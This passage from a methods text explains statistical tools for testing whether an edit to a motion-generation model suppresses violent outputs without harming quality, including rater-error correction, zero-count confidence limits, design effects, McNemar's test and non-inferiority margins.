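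Raters also make mistakes, and the hidden clips with known answers described in the previous section can help correct for them. Suppose raters catch 90% of the hidden punches and pass 95% of the hidden waves. The Rogan–Gladen formula then lowers an observed harm rate of 30% only slightly, to 29.4%, but lowers an observed 6% to 1.2%. For a very effective intervention, the raters' false alarms could therefore account for most of the harm that appears to remain. Real recordings are probably easier to judge than edited outputs, so this correction is only approximate.

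### What zero harmful outputs can rule out

A developer may hope that people will find no harmful outputs at all. How reassuring this is depends on how many outputs they checked. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in n independent tries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% one-sided confidence:

| Outputs checked, none harmful | Highest plausible rate |
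|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 or more outputs, 3/n is a good approximation. HumanML3D has about thirty beating sequences, so if an edited model were given one prompt for each and produced no violence, its true rate of violent outputs could still be almost one in ten.

These limits assume that someone who can recognise the harm has looked at every output. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.5 flags nothing in 300 outputs, the limit is about 2% instead of 1%. If nobody knows the detector's sensitivity on the edited outputs, the limit can't be calculated.

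The usual formula for prediction-powered inference is also unreliable when the remaining harm is near zero. If people label 200 outputs and agree with the detector on all of them, the formula treats the detector as perfect. But the detector could still miss harm in up to 1.5% of outputs, and a tester should allow for that.

### Several outputs from one prompt

Generating five outputs from each prompt is much easier than writing five times as many prompts, but the extra outputs are worth less. If a model produces a punch from a prompt with one seed, it will probably do so with another. With k outputs per prompt and a correlation ρ between outputs from the same prompt, the total should be divided by the *design effect*:

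1 + (k − 1)ρ

For 300 prompts with five seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 1,500 outputs are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. With 20 seeds per prompt, the 6,000 outputs would be equivalent to only 571, and more seeds could never raise this above 600. An evaluator who can collect 1,500 ratings would do better to rate one output from each of 1,500 prompts, if that many suitable prompts exist.

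If none of the 1,500 outputs is harmful, the limit is about 0.6%, rather than the 0.2% a tester would get by treating them as independent. But a tester can't estimate ρ without any harmful outputs, so a cautious one could assume that all five outputs from a prompt would always agree. That leaves 300 independent results and a limit of 1%.

When some outputs are harmful, a *cluster bootstrap* accounts for the correlation without a formula. The tester randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, and keeps all the outputs from each one. The tester repeats this thousands of times, recalculating the estimate each time, to see how much it varies.

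*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times, because pairs of reviews of the same paper are related. Each time, it also resampled the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, which were estimated from only 164 labelled pairs, so the interval included the uncertainty in those estimates.

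The bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty when no outputs in the sample are harmful, since every redrawn set would also contain none. Several ratings of one output, or several views of one 3D object, still count as one output. They make the verdict on that output more reliable but provide no information about what the model does with other prompts.

### Testing the change in harm

A developer who has paired outputs from the two models by prompt should also analyse them as pairs. Suppose that people judge one output from each model for 200 prompts:

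| | Harmful after | Harmless after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful before | 50 | 70 |
| Harmless before | 10 | 70 |

The number of harmful outputs falls from 120 to 60, or from 60% to 30%. The 120 prompts whose verdict stayed the same don't show whether harm rose or fell, so *McNemar's test* uses only the other 80, of which 70 improved and 10 got worse. If the intervention had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 70 to 10 would almost never happen.

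Pairing also gives a more precise estimate. The 95% interval for the drop of 30 points is ±7.7 points, compared with ±9.3 if the outputs came from two unrelated sets of prompts. The advantage is larger when the same prompts tend to produce harmful outputs from both models.

With few prompts, even a large effect can be uncertain. If eight outputs improve and two get worse, an intervention with no effect would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. If each prompt has several seeds, the tester can average the results for each prompt before comparing them, so that each prompt counts once.

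### Testing whether quality has survived

Researchers hope to find a difference between the two models when they test suppression, but not when they test quality. A small enough quality test will almost never find a statistically significant difference, however much damage the intervention did. Even so, researchers often conclude that the intervention did no damage because they found no significant difference on safe prompts.

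Suppose that people find 18 of 20 safe motions acceptable before an intervention and 15 of 20 afterwards, because four got worse and one improved. The share rated acceptable has fallen by 15 percentage points, yet McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.38, far from significant. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that quality was preserved, because testing fewer prompts makes such a result more likely even when quality has fallen.

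A *non-inferiority test* reverses the usual burden of proof. The developer must state the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and then show that the true loss is smaller. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. For 400 safe prompts, people accept 360 of the unedited model's motions (90%) and 352 of the edited model's (88%). The edited model's motion is unacceptable for 20 prompts where the unedited model's was acceptable, and the reverse is true for 12.

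The measured loss is 2 points. Its standard error is √(32 − 8²/400)/400, or 1.41 points, where 32 is the number of verdicts that changed and 8 is 20 − 12. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the loss is 2 + 1.645 × 1.41 = 4.3 points. This is below 5, so the edited model passes.

The result depends on the size of the test, even when the measured loss is always 2 points:

| Safe prompts | Got worse | Improved | p-value for any difference | Upper limit for the loss | Passes? |
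|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 0.73 | 6.6 points | no |
| 400 | 20 | 12 | 0.22 | 4.3 points | yes |
| 1,600 | 80 | 48 | 0.006 | 3.2 points | yes |

With 100 prompts, there is no significant difference, but the loss could easily exceed the margin that the developer had declared acceptable in advance. With 1,600 prompts, the edited model is clearly worse, but the loss is within that margin.

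The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards tends to be set just above the measured loss. The margin should also be in units that mean something to users. An animator can decide whether five more unacceptable motions in every hundred is acceptable. A margin of 0.01 in R@1 is much harder to justify, because nobody knows how many spoiled motions it corresponds to.

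One margin for all safe prompts may also be too lenient. If an intervention ruined every throwing motion and throws made up 3% of the retain set, the average loss would be only 3 points. Erasure tends to damage neighbouring concepts first, so movements close to the erased ones, such as throws and reaches, need a separate test with enough prompts.

If an AI judge rates the quality, its errors can affect this test as much as they affect a suppression test. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other language model, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 4.6 points behind. A bias of that size could make an undamaged model fail a 5-point test or, in the other direction, let a damaged one pass. Prediction-powered inference also works for quality ratings, so the tester could correct for this bias with a few hundred human labels on safe outputs from each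 model.
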